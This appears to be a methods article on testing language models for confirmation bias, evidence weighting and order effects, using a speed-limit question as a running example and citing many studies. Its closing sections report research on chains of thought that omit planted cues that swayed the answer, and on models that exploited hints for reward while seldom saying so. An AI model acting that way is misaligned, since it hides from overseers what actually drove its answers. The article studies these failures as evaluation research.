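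A tester can also create a slope by choosing the evidence. Suppose the model gets supporting evidence on half the questions and opposing evidence on the other half, whatever the truth, and each piece multiplies or divides the odds by 4. A claim that starts at 90% goes to 97% or 69%, an average fall of 7 points, and a claim that starts at 10% rises by 7 points on average. Even a model that applies Bayes' rule exactly would therefore have a slope of −0.17. The Martingale Score suits evidence that turns up as it would in the world, but when a tester has chosen the evidence, it is better to measure the weight of the prior directly, as described below.

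### What the link with accuracy answers

He and colleagues compared the score with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, setups with a slope near zero scored slightly below 0.25, but the fitted line was already above 0.25 at a slope of about 0.04.

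Setups with steeper slopes forecast worse, which is a good reply to the objection about underconfidence. In the example with a slope of 2, the model's Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0 because the model was right to move away from the middle. If corrections of that kind explained most of the differences in slope, we would expect setups with steeper slopes to forecast better. He and colleagues found the opposite, and the association remained after they allowed for differences between models, prompts and reasoning methods.

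But the reply covers only forecasting. He et al. found no such link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. ChangeMyView has the highest average slope but no correct answers to check against, so its result is the most open to the objection. The comparison is also between setups, so some of the slope within each setup could still come from something other than confirmation bias. Across all the data, reasoning moved the models slightly closer to the truth on average.

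When the answers are known, a tester can check this more directly by comparing the model's Brier scores before and after it reads the evidence. A positive slope suggests that the model started out underconfident if its score improves, but is much harder to justify if its score gets worse.

### How the first answer shapes the reasoning

A positive slope shows that views harden during reasoning, but not how. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question when it answered directly, then had it reason and answer again. They treated a model's belief as strong when most of the probability fell on one option.

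Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When the model's direct answer was confident, its reasoning was shorter and more likely to support that answer. It explained the favoured option and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The quality of the reasoning was also less closely related to the final answer on these questions, which suggests that the model was relying on its initial belief. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on this test from 71% to 69% but raised it from 22% to 34% on algebra problems.

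Wan and colleagues then gave one model (the reader) reasoning that another model had written, choosing cases where the reasoning supported a different option from the reader's direct answer. The table shows how often the reader followed the reasoning.

| Reader and test | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
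| Mistral, SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |
| OLMo, SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |

A fair reasoner would also show the pattern that Wan and colleagues call confirmation bias. Suppose the other model's reasoning should divide the odds on the reader's answer by 4. A reader that starts at 95% has odds of 19:1, which fall to 4.75:1, so it should keep its answer. A reader that starts at 60% has odds of 1.5:1, which fall to 0.375:1, so it should switch. Strong beliefs should be harder to overturn, so a test for bias has to check whether they are harder to overturn than they should be. The percentages can't show this without a measure of how strong the other model's reasoning was.

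The evidence is more damaging when the first answer is known to be wrong and the model learns nothing new. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares direct answers with answers after full reasoning and finds that models often reason their way to the same mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which the open model gpt-oss-20b, trying to recall a date, goes from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new information. The date is wrong. The paper also describes models inventing details that support their first guess.

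### Separating the prior from the evidence

A model may change its view too little because it gives its prior too much weight or the evidence too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model tested changed its view less than Bayes' rule requires, but the size of the change alone doesn't identify the cause. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in research on people.

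Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate the two. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + e

The evidence term, e, is how far the new information pushes the answer. The prior weight, w, is how much of the model's earlier view carries over. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1 and e to be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If w is above 1, the model counts its prior more than once, and if w is below 1, it discards part of it.

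Suppose a model is 90% sure that the speed limit works, which is a log-odds of 2.2. It then reads evidence that is about 4.5 times as likely if the limit doesn't work, which should lower the log-odds by 1.5.

| Prior weight | Final log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.88 − 1.5 = −0.62 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 − 1.5 = 1.8 | 86% |

The model with a weight of 0.4 reverses its answer on evidence that should only have made it less sure. The model with a weight of 1.5 barely moves, falling from 90% to 86%. But a tester who saw only that fall could explain it equally well with a weight of 1 and evidence worth −0.4.

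To tell these apart, the tester needs several starting positions and evidence of the same strength. If the first claim goes from 90% to 35%, and equally strong evidence takes a second from 60% to 21%, their starting log-odds differ by 1.8 and their final log-odds by 0.7. The weight is 0.7/1.8, or about 0.4. With many claims, the tester fits a line predicting final log-odds from starting log-odds. Its slope is the weight and its intercept is the evidence term. When the positions are shares of runs, a share of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, which the tester can avoid by adding half a run to each count. Measurement error in the shares also lowers the estimated weight, so the runs should be split as before.

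A model's direct estimate of how strong the evidence is can be unreliable as a value for e. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that models asked for a log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign. The models did better when asked to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the observation would be if the claim were true and again if it were false.

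### Models that discount their own view

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models. In a typical arithmetic trial, the model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator or the user reports 137. They had computed beforehand the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, so they could compare reports on the same problem that proposed answers with different initial probabilities.

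In the nine models tested on arithmetic this way, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Across word problems, logic puzzles and physics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The arithmetic weights were between 0.30 and 0.85 when the user suggested the answer, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when a tool reported it. The small model Gemma-4-E4B gave its earlier preference no weight when a tool reported the answer.

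The same models accepted a wrong answer much more often when they already leaned towards it. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A gap like this can arise without confirmation bias, because under Bayes' rule a suggestion is more convincing if it was already plausible. The weights show that these models relied on their priors less than the rule requires.

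Part of that discount may be sensible. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a correction for overconfidence to Gemma 3 12B, and it amounts to a weight of 1/3.3, or 0.3. A model that applied such a correction only when it received outside information would have a low weight and might be more accurate as a result.

This explanation fits the logic puzzle results poorly. Kawada and Kellis asked the models, in separate trials, to check proposed solutions that broke the rules. Most models rejected at least 90% of them when they had room to work through the puzzles. When the same solutions were offered as suggestions, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every solution despite having rejected them all, so it could do the check but didn't use it when answering.

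People may show a milder version of the same combination. In an experiment described in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants gave their earlier beliefs a weight below 1 and overreacted to informative clues.

### Excess movement and the biochemistry experiments

Another measure, excess movement, comes from economics and suits a model that reports its view several times. For a yes-or-no claim, each step's movement is the square of the change in probability, and the uncertainty at any point is p(1 − p). *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that a Bayesian's total movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, however strong the evidence is, so large movements are justified only if they tend to reduce uncertainty.

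In the earlier example, the model at 70% moves to 82% or 44%. Its expected movement is 0.032, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.21 to 0.178. A model that goes from 50% to 80% and back twice has moved by 0.36 without becoming more certain. If this is typical of it, the model is overreacting. A model that goes from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% has moved by only 0.03, while its uncertainty has fallen by 0.15. If most of its views develop like this, it is becoming certain without enough information. Measurement error adds twice its variance to the movement at each step, and the tester has to subtract this.

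Akke and colleagues applied both measures to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models searched published experimental data for the best protein, catalyst or other candidate. At each step, a model chose a batch of candidates, received their measured results and chose again. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. As a check, the researchers also inferred the model's beliefs from the candidates the model chose. The two estimates correlated at 0.76.

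After correction for noise, every model overreacted on all six datasets used for this analysis. Beliefs moved too much, and the Martingale Score was negative, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in a typical later step, as if the first few data points had replaced most of what the model believed. The models still overreacted when the chemistry was hidden. In one version, the ingredients had names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so knowledge of the subject could not help or mislead the model.

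However, the noise correction doesn't account for overconfident initial guesses, which also produce a negative slope and excess movement. A model that starts with firm guesses about a catalyst and abandons them when the data arrive may have been overconfident at first but responded properly to the data. The experiments therefore rule out entrenchment in this setting more convincingly than they show that the models misread the results.

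### When models cling and when they give way

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models were in different situations. He and colleagues mostly measured how models reasoned over material they already had, where an early leaning can grow stronger with each sentence. Kawada and Kellis gave models an answer from outside, and Akke and colleagues gave them fresh data. Together, the findings suggest that models tend to hold on to a position when they have only their own reasoning to go on, but give it up too easily when they receive something new.

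Other work on new information is mostly consistent with this. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B overreacted to the latest value when it forecast a series of numbers. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), models changed their forecasts after minor news that had not changed the comparison forecasters' predictions. Models can also treat repetition as new evidence. Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discounted a message repeated word for word, but in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one document were often almost as persuasive as separate documents. Five summaries of one speed-limit study could therefore change a model's view nearly as much as five separate studies.

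There are exceptions. Kumaran and colleagues' models gave too much weight to opposing advice but tended to keep their first answer when it was shown to them. *DERELAB* (2026), a test in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, found signs of confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, even though the models received new information. The bias was close to zero for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons at length, was the least entrenched model in He and colleagues' study. But longer reasoning does not reliably remove the bias, because it often led other models back to their first mistake.

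A tester can find out which tendency affects the answers to the speed-limit question by adding a third set of runs in which the model reasons at length without any studies. If the model answers "yes" in 76% of direct runs, 90% of runs with reasoning alone and 84% of runs with reasoning and the studies, the studies have lowered its support for the limit. Comparing only the first and last figures would make it seem that the studies had raised it.

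## Changing the order of the evidence

If a model decides early, the studies it reads first should influence its answer more than those it reads last. A tester can check this by giving the model the same ten studies in a different order. Any change in the answer beyond ordinary variation is an order effect, called primacy if it favours the earliest items and recency if it favours the latest. The test takes little effort and works on any model, but it is easy to read too much into the result.

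### Why the order should not matter

Under Bayes' rule, each study multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the order of the studies doesn't change the final odds. Suppose the odds that the limit works start at 1:1, one study has a ratio of 4 and another has a ratio of 1/2. If the model reads the favourable study first, its probability should go from 50% to 80% and then to 67%. If it reads the unfavourable study first, its probability should go from 50% to 33% and then to 67%.

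This also holds when the studies overlap. If two studies used the same hospital records, the second adds less than it would on its own, so its ratio depends on what the reader already knows. But the probability of seeing both results is the same whichever comes first:

P(A | H) × P(B | A, H) = P(B | H) × P(A | B, H)

For instance, each study might have a ratio of 4 on its own and only 1.5 after the other, so the combined ratio is 6 in either order.

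The exception is when the order itself carries information. Search results usually list the most relevant items first, so a reader has some reason to give those more weight. In a debate, later speakers answer earlier ones. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) describes an experiment that shuffled the arguments in online debates but kept the links showing which argument attacked or supported which. With the order shuffled, Llama 3 70B, an open model, generally became worse at ranking the arguments by strength.

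For the speed-limit test, the tester should therefore shuffle the studies and tell the model that their order is random. The tester must also remove phrases such as "unlike the previous study". Dates can stay as long as they are part of each study's own text.

### Order effects in people

Asch (1946) read volunteers a list of adjectives describing an imaginary person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The first group formed a better impression of the person. This is a primacy effect, in which earlier information has more influence than later information.

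Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) worked out when each effect tends to appear. People who revise their opinion after every item usually show recency, partly because an unfavourable item lowers a high opinion more than it lowers a low one. People who judge only once, at the end of a short and simple series, are more likely to show primacy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes later research in which people gave the most recent outcome disproportionate weight. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether the model will answer after each study or only at the end, and keep the two kinds of run separate.

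### Setting up the test

With two or three documents, the tester can use every possible order. Ten studies can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so the tester needs a balanced subset. One way to get one is to start from a random order and repeatedly move the first study to the end, which produces ten orders in which each study occupies each place once. Reversing each order gives ten more. For any pair of studies, each then comes before the other in ten of the twenty orders.

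A simpler version uses one argument for the limit and one against, similar in length, strength and form. The form of the evidence can have a large effect on a model's answers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave twelve models evidence both as ordinary text and as "triples" of the kind found in databases, such as (Colonia Roma, located in, Mexico City). Qwen3-8B's score on one set of questions fell from 86 to 22 out of 100 when the triples were wrong and the text was right, but only to 76 when the text was wrong and the triples were right.

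To match the arguments' strength, the tester can give the model each one alone and check that the two shift its starting position by similar amounts in opposite directions. The tester can also write one argument as a mirror image of the other, so that "injuries fell by 12%" becomes "injuries rose by 12%" in an otherwise identical study. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because both orders contain the same two arguments. The main risk is that the model sides with a much stronger argument in nearly every run, which would hide any order effect.

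Some tests move one study around among neutral filler, but the filler itself can change the answer. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers lengthened medical cases by repeating clinical evidence or by adding irrelevant text. Neither addition gave the model new information about the patient, yet its next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. The tester should use the same filler in the same order every time, so that only the study's position changes.

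The baseline is a set of identical repeats, with the same arguments in the same order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdicts of models acting as judges in 11% to 58% of trials. It compared these changes with how consistently the models decided the same cases without any arguments. That baseline may understate the variation between identical repeats, because two good opposing arguments can turn a clear case into a close one, and a model's verdicts in a close case will vary more from run to run even if the order has no effect.

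### A worked example

Suppose the model reads one argument for the limit and one against, then answers yes or no. It favours the limit in 64 of 100 runs when the favourable argument comes first, and in 47 of 100 runs when it comes second. The standard test for a difference between two shares is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the average of the two shares (0.555) and n is the number of runs in each order (100). This gives 0.17/0.070, or about 2.4. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the model probably does show primacy. How much is far less certain, since the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 31 points.

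Averaging the shares from the two orders, which is called counterbalancing, gives 55.5% as an estimate of the model's leaning. This removes the direction of an order effect but can hide the size of a real preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a paper on whether models prefer model-written text, gives the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time, whatever it is. In the other 20% of cases, it picks model-written text 90% of the time. The balanced average is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which looks like a slight preference even though the real one may be very strong. The tester should therefore report the share for each order as well as the average.

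Counting how often the answer flips when the order changes can exaggerate the order effect, because sampled answers also vary between runs in the same order. In the speed-limit example, two runs in different orders would disagree 51% of the time, but two runs in the same order would disagree 48% of the time on average. The excess is the square of the difference between the shares (0.17² ≈ 0.03), so even a substantial order effect adds few flips. Flip rates are more useful when the tester reads token probabilities directly, because the answer in each order is then nearly fixed.

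### Why primacy is not proof of an early decision

The 17-point difference has at least two possible explanations. The model may have formed a view from the first argument, which then affected how it interpreted the second. Or it may give more weight to text near the beginning, whatever that text contains.

The second explanation is plausible because of how models process text. Most models read from left to right, so the first study can affect how they process all the others. Each token draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

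In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to memorise lists of random nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list, in any order, tended to begin with the first words, while those that had to repeat only the last few words did best on the words nearest the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together remembered the two ends of the list better than the middle.

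The researchers also compared model designs. A recurrent network, an older type of model that reads from left to right, showed strong primacy, while T5, which can use the words on both sides of each word, showed none. Disrupting the attention sinks removed primacy from the GPT-2 and Llama models but had little effect on their memory for the last few words.

Recalling nouns is much simpler than weighing arguments, and these models were far smaller than the ones people use. But random nouns don't support or oppose any position, so the models can't have been defending one, which shows that a model's design and training alone can produce primacy.

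A model may show no order effect because it ignored the evidence. If it settled on "yes" when it read the question, it would give the same answer whatever the order of the ten studies. The test can therefore catch a model that decides after the first study or two, but not one that decides before reading any.

### Rating the same study after different first arguments

Research on people offers a way to separate the two explanations. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The Distortion of Information During Decisions*, tested whether people interpret new information in favour of the option they currently prefer. People did so when the researchers had led them to favour one option at the start, and also when they began with no preference and gradually came to lean one way. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion because it happens before the person has decided. Both effects were larger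 than the distortion that followed a decision, when people look for ways to justify their choice.

Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, used the standard method with 50 family doctors. In one case, each doctor first saw three signs that pointed strongly to one of two diagnoses, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and then rated several more signs that supported both equally. The baseline was the average rating each sign had received in earlier studies from doctors who were prevented from forming a leading diagnosis. If a doctor rated a sign as more favourable to the leading diagnosis than the baseline, the difference counted as distortion.

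This method suits language models well, because separate runs can take the place of separate groups of doctors. For the speed limit, the tester picks an ambiguous study, such as one that found fewer serious injuries but more minor ones, and puts it second in every run. The first item is an argument for the limit, an argument against it, or neutral text of the same length. The model then rates the study alone, from −10 (strong evidence against the limit) to +10 (strong evidence for it). The distortion is half the difference between the average ratings:

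distortion = (rating after the argument for − rating after the argument against) / 2

Suppose the ratings average +1.7 after the argument for the limit, −0.9 after the argument against it and +0.5 after neutral text. The distortion is 1.3 points. Compared with neutral text, the argument for the limit raised the rating by 1.2 points and the argument against lowered it by 1.4, so both contributed to the distortion.

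The study is in the same place every time, so its position can't explain a difference in its rating. If the rating moves towards the first argument's side, the first argument has changed how the model reads later evidence. If the rating doesn't change but the final answer still depends on the order, the cause is more likely the weight the model gives to each position. The rating can also move away from the first argument's side, for example when an average study looks poor after an excellent one.

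The first argument must not give the model a good reason to rate the study differently. If the argument includes the fact that injuries were falling everywhere that year, the model should give less weight to a simple before-and-after comparison. The safest first argument contains no information about the later study's methods or the conditions in which it took place.

The way the tester asks can also affect the result. A single scale from "against" to "for" can't show whether the model is overrating the side it favours or underrating the other. Two scales, one for each side, can show this, but Nurek and Kostopoulou found that the choice of scales changed how doctors talked about the less favoured diagnosis. A tester could use each version in separate runs and see whether the results agree.

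The tester should get the final answer from separate runs too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), asking for likelihoods before the prior and posterior changed the probabilities that two models reported, but had no such effect on people. The tester also shouldn't ask for a verdict between the first argument and the study, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer can sway a later one.

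A large experiment in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) comes close to this test. Twelve models judged items in code review, content moderation and nutrition. Each item appeared either in a new conversation or after a series of other items that had received mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers changed the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations for items the model was unsure about and 0.15 for items it already judged consistently.

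Mock jurors show a related pattern. *Diverging Decisions?*, a review of jury research, reports that they are more likely to distort evidence when it is ambiguous, even after being warned not to. They also distort it more when they are confident in the verdict they currently favor. But the earlier items in Temkit's experiment were about other things, such as a different piece of code, so the models may have been continuing a pattern of answers rather than reading evidence to fit a view about one question.

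There is also evidence that later information influences models' answers, sometimes for the worse. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, misleading evidence shifted the models towards a wrong diagnosis even when it arrived after they had enough information to make the right one.

### Tests with two conflicting documents

The clearest results on order come from Han, Lan and Kilicoglu's *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026). They gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. They swapped the order of the two documents and read each answer from the token probabilities, with reasoning turned off.

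All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. Their average accuracy was 82.5% in that order and 71.4% when the correct document came last. When a model's answer changed with the order, its answers had matched either the first document both times or the last document both times. The last two columns of the table show how often each happened, calculated from the published accuracies and flip rates.

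| Model | Accuracy, correct document first | Accuracy, correct document last | Questions where the model sided with the first document both times | Questions where it sided with the last both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 109 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 140 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 146 | 6 |
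| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 62 | 43 |

When the order changes Qwen3-8B's answer, the model almost always goes with the first document. Llama also favours the first document overall, but it went with the last one on 74 questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, 105 of 920 answers depend on the order, 62 in one direction and 43 in the other, a difference that could be chance. Because these changes nearly cancel out, its average accuracy barely depends on the order.

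The models could be very confident in both orders. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% when the supporting document came first, and gave "no" almost 100% when the other document came first. A tester who saw only one of these answers could not tell from the model's confidence that the order had decided it.

The first document did not fully determine the models' answers, though. With only the incorrect document, the models averaged 42.5%, and adding the correct one after it raised the average to 71.4%. If they had already decided after the first document, the second would have made little difference.

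Order can matter even more when models judge debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a group of model judges that were mostly right before they read a debate. Gemma's accuracy in this group rose from 77% to 95% when the argument for the correct statement came first, but fell to 29% when it came second. Llama's and Qwen's accuracy changed in the same directions.

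The debaters in that experiment wrote their arguments simultaneously. The paper cites earlier work that found judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, perhaps because the second speaker could reply to the first. When models debate among themselves, speaking first can be an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of one strong model and two weaker ones reached the right answer in 68.8% of cases when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The effect may fade during a longer exchange. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three models, one neutral and two partisan. Whoever spoke first shifted attitudes in the early rounds, but the difference between speaking orders had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

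### Moving one finding among ten

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models as well as small ones. Their test uses real biological hypotheses, such as whether a particular drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. To study order, they placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or last in a list of ten results. The other nine were neutral and always appeared in the same order. The model read the whole list and then gave a probability that the hypothesis was true.

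The table shows how much higher this probability was when the strong result came first than when it came later. The differences are in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), so an increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Ibis0 is the researchers' version of Qwen3, trained to give accurate probabilities.

| Model | First-place effect (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
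| Ibis0, classifier that outputs only a number | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Both versions of Qwen3 show primacy, GPT-5.6 Sol shows no clear first-place effect, and Claude Opus 5 gives slightly more weight to the result when it comes later. These effects are small. The largest would raise a probability of 50% to 56%, and Claude's would lower it to 48%.

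Reasoning before answering lowered the first-place effect by almost half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. In Ibis0, this turned slight primacy into a slight preference for later positions. Training for accurate probabilities did not prevent primacy. The Ibis0 classifier made the best forecasts in the study but also showed the most primacy.

Without reasoning, Ibis0 gave the result about as much extra weight when it came last as when it came first. A tester who compared only those two positions would have found no effect, so it helps to include a few positions in between.

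A strong first result might count for more because of its position, or because the model then reads the nine neutral results as mildly supportive. This experiment can't separate these two explanations for primacy, but asking the model to rate one of the neutral results would help.

### When models favour the latest evidence

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeated Asch's experiment with 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative, but one description began with the positive ones. When GPT-4o had to choose, it picked the candidate with the positive adjectives first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked each equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time because the candidates were identical.

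The pattern reversed when the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude gave most pairs equal scores, but when the scores differed, all three models usually preferred the candidate whose positive adjectives came last. Gemini preferred that candidate in 59% of pairs and the other candidate in only 1.5%. GPT-4o therefore showed primacy in one format and recency in the other with the same adjectives. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test a model in the format people will use.

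Kawada and Kellis give a mathematical reason to expect recency when evidence arrives in steps. In their law, the model multiplies its earlier log-odds by a prior weight w each time it receives something new. After two pieces of evidence, e₁ and e₂, this gives

final log-odds = w² × prior log-odds + w × e₁ + e₂

The weight w applies to the first piece of evidence but not to the second, so the later piece counts for more if w is below 1, and the earlier piece does if w is above 1. Suppose a model starts at 50%, then reads evidence worth +1.5 in log-odds for the limit, and then equally strong evidence against it. With a weight of 1, it ends at 50%. With a weight of 0.4, it ends at 29%, or at 71% if the order is reversed. The measured weights were all below 1, so the law predicts recency, meaning that later evidence counts for more.

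This fits poorly with the primacy effect that Han and colleagues found. The format might explain the difference, because Han and colleagues put both documents in one prompt and asked for a single answer at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn found a similar difference between formats in people. But Hämäläinen's models also gave a single rating at the end of a short list, and they showed recency, so the models match the human pattern only loosely at best.

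Confidence can also depend on order. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked models to guess the shape of a mathematical curve while revealing points on it one at a time. The models often started out confident, became less so as they saw more points, and then recovered. Their confidence fell earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer while barely changing their predictions. The order could also change their final predictions, even though they had seen all the same points by then. Lei and Cooper ran a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on the same points, and it ended in the same state regardless of order.

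Developers can reduce order effects through training. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that adding a term for order to the training objective made a model's conclusions more consistent across orders. Someone who only needs a fair answer about the speed limit can more simply have the model rate each study in a separate conversation, then combine the ratings with a program. This prevents one study from influencing how the model reads another, although the model's starting position can still influence every rating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also supports leaving the calculation to a program. It reports that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation but could make complex updates with suitable tools.

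### Putting the question before or after the evidence

The position of the question in the prompt may also matter. Han and colleagues put it before both documents. Their models could answer 82% of the questions correctly without any documents, so they may already have favoured an answer before reading the first document.

A question placed after the studies can't affect how the model reads them, although the topic is easy to guess from ten studies about speed limits. A tester can compare putting the question first with putting it last by running both orders of the arguments in each layout. Suppose 64% and 47% of answers favour the limit with the question first, but 53% and 50% do with the question last. The order effect falls from 17 points to 3, which suggests that seeing the question before the studies contributed to the effect.

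This comparison needs more runs than the basic test. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the 14-point fall has a standard error of about 10 points and could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each, the standard error is about 5 points. The tester should also ask simple factual questions about the studies in both layouts, since a model that reads the studies without being told what to look for may miss relevant details.

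In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered the internal activations of three small models to make them answer from memory or copy from a supplied text. This worked similarly, with slight differences, whether the question came first or last. However, each prompt contained one short text and no competing arguments, so the result doesn't show how much the question's position affects primacy.

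## Keeping the evidence fixed and changing the favoured answer

A tester can also keep the evidence and its order fixed and change only which answer the prompt favours. Suppose the model reads the ten speed-limit studies in two sets of runs. In one set the user mentions having campaigned for the limit, and in the other, against it. If the model answers "yes" in 90% of the first set and 68% of the second, the studies can't explain the 22-point difference, because they were the same both times.

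With this paired design, the tester doesn't need to know how far the studies should move a model, because the right conclusion is the same for both prompts. The tester can't tell from the difference alone which set of answers is closer to a fair reading, so it helps to add a third set of answers, to a prompt in which the user expresses no view. If the model answers "yes" to that prompt 88% of the time, the remark about campaigning against the limit accounts for nearly all of the difference.

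### Planted cues

Most paired tests of language models add a planted cue to one of the two prompts. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

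The usual version asks each question once without the cue and once with it, then sorts the pairs into three groups:

- The model switched to the cue if only its second answer matches the cued one.
- It resisted the cue if neither answer matches.
- It already agreed if its uncued answer was the cued one.

A model can't switch to an answer it already gave, so questions where its original answer matched the cue don't belong in the denominator of the switch rate. If a tester plants cues on 260 questions and the model had already given the cued answer on 60 of them, 40 switches to the cued answer give a rate of 40 out of 200, or 20%. The tester should separately count changes to an answer that is neither the original nor the cued one, because the cue may still have changed the reasoning.

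Some of the 40 answers would have switched anyway, since answers vary from run to run. To find out how many, the tester runs the 200 questions a second time without the cue and counts the answers that move to the option the cue would have named. If 22 do, the cue accounts for only about 18 switches, or 9% of the questions. Both counts are noisy, so the 95% interval for those 18 switches could be as wide as about 3 to 33, if no question switches in both comparisons.

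Chance switches also distort estimates of how often a model's chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence. Suppose the chain of thought cites the cue as a reason in 16 of the 40 switches, a rate of 40%. About 22 of the 40 switches happened by chance, so the cue caused only about 18. Among those, the rate could be as high as 16 out of 18, or 89%.

### How often the reasoning credits the cue

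In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

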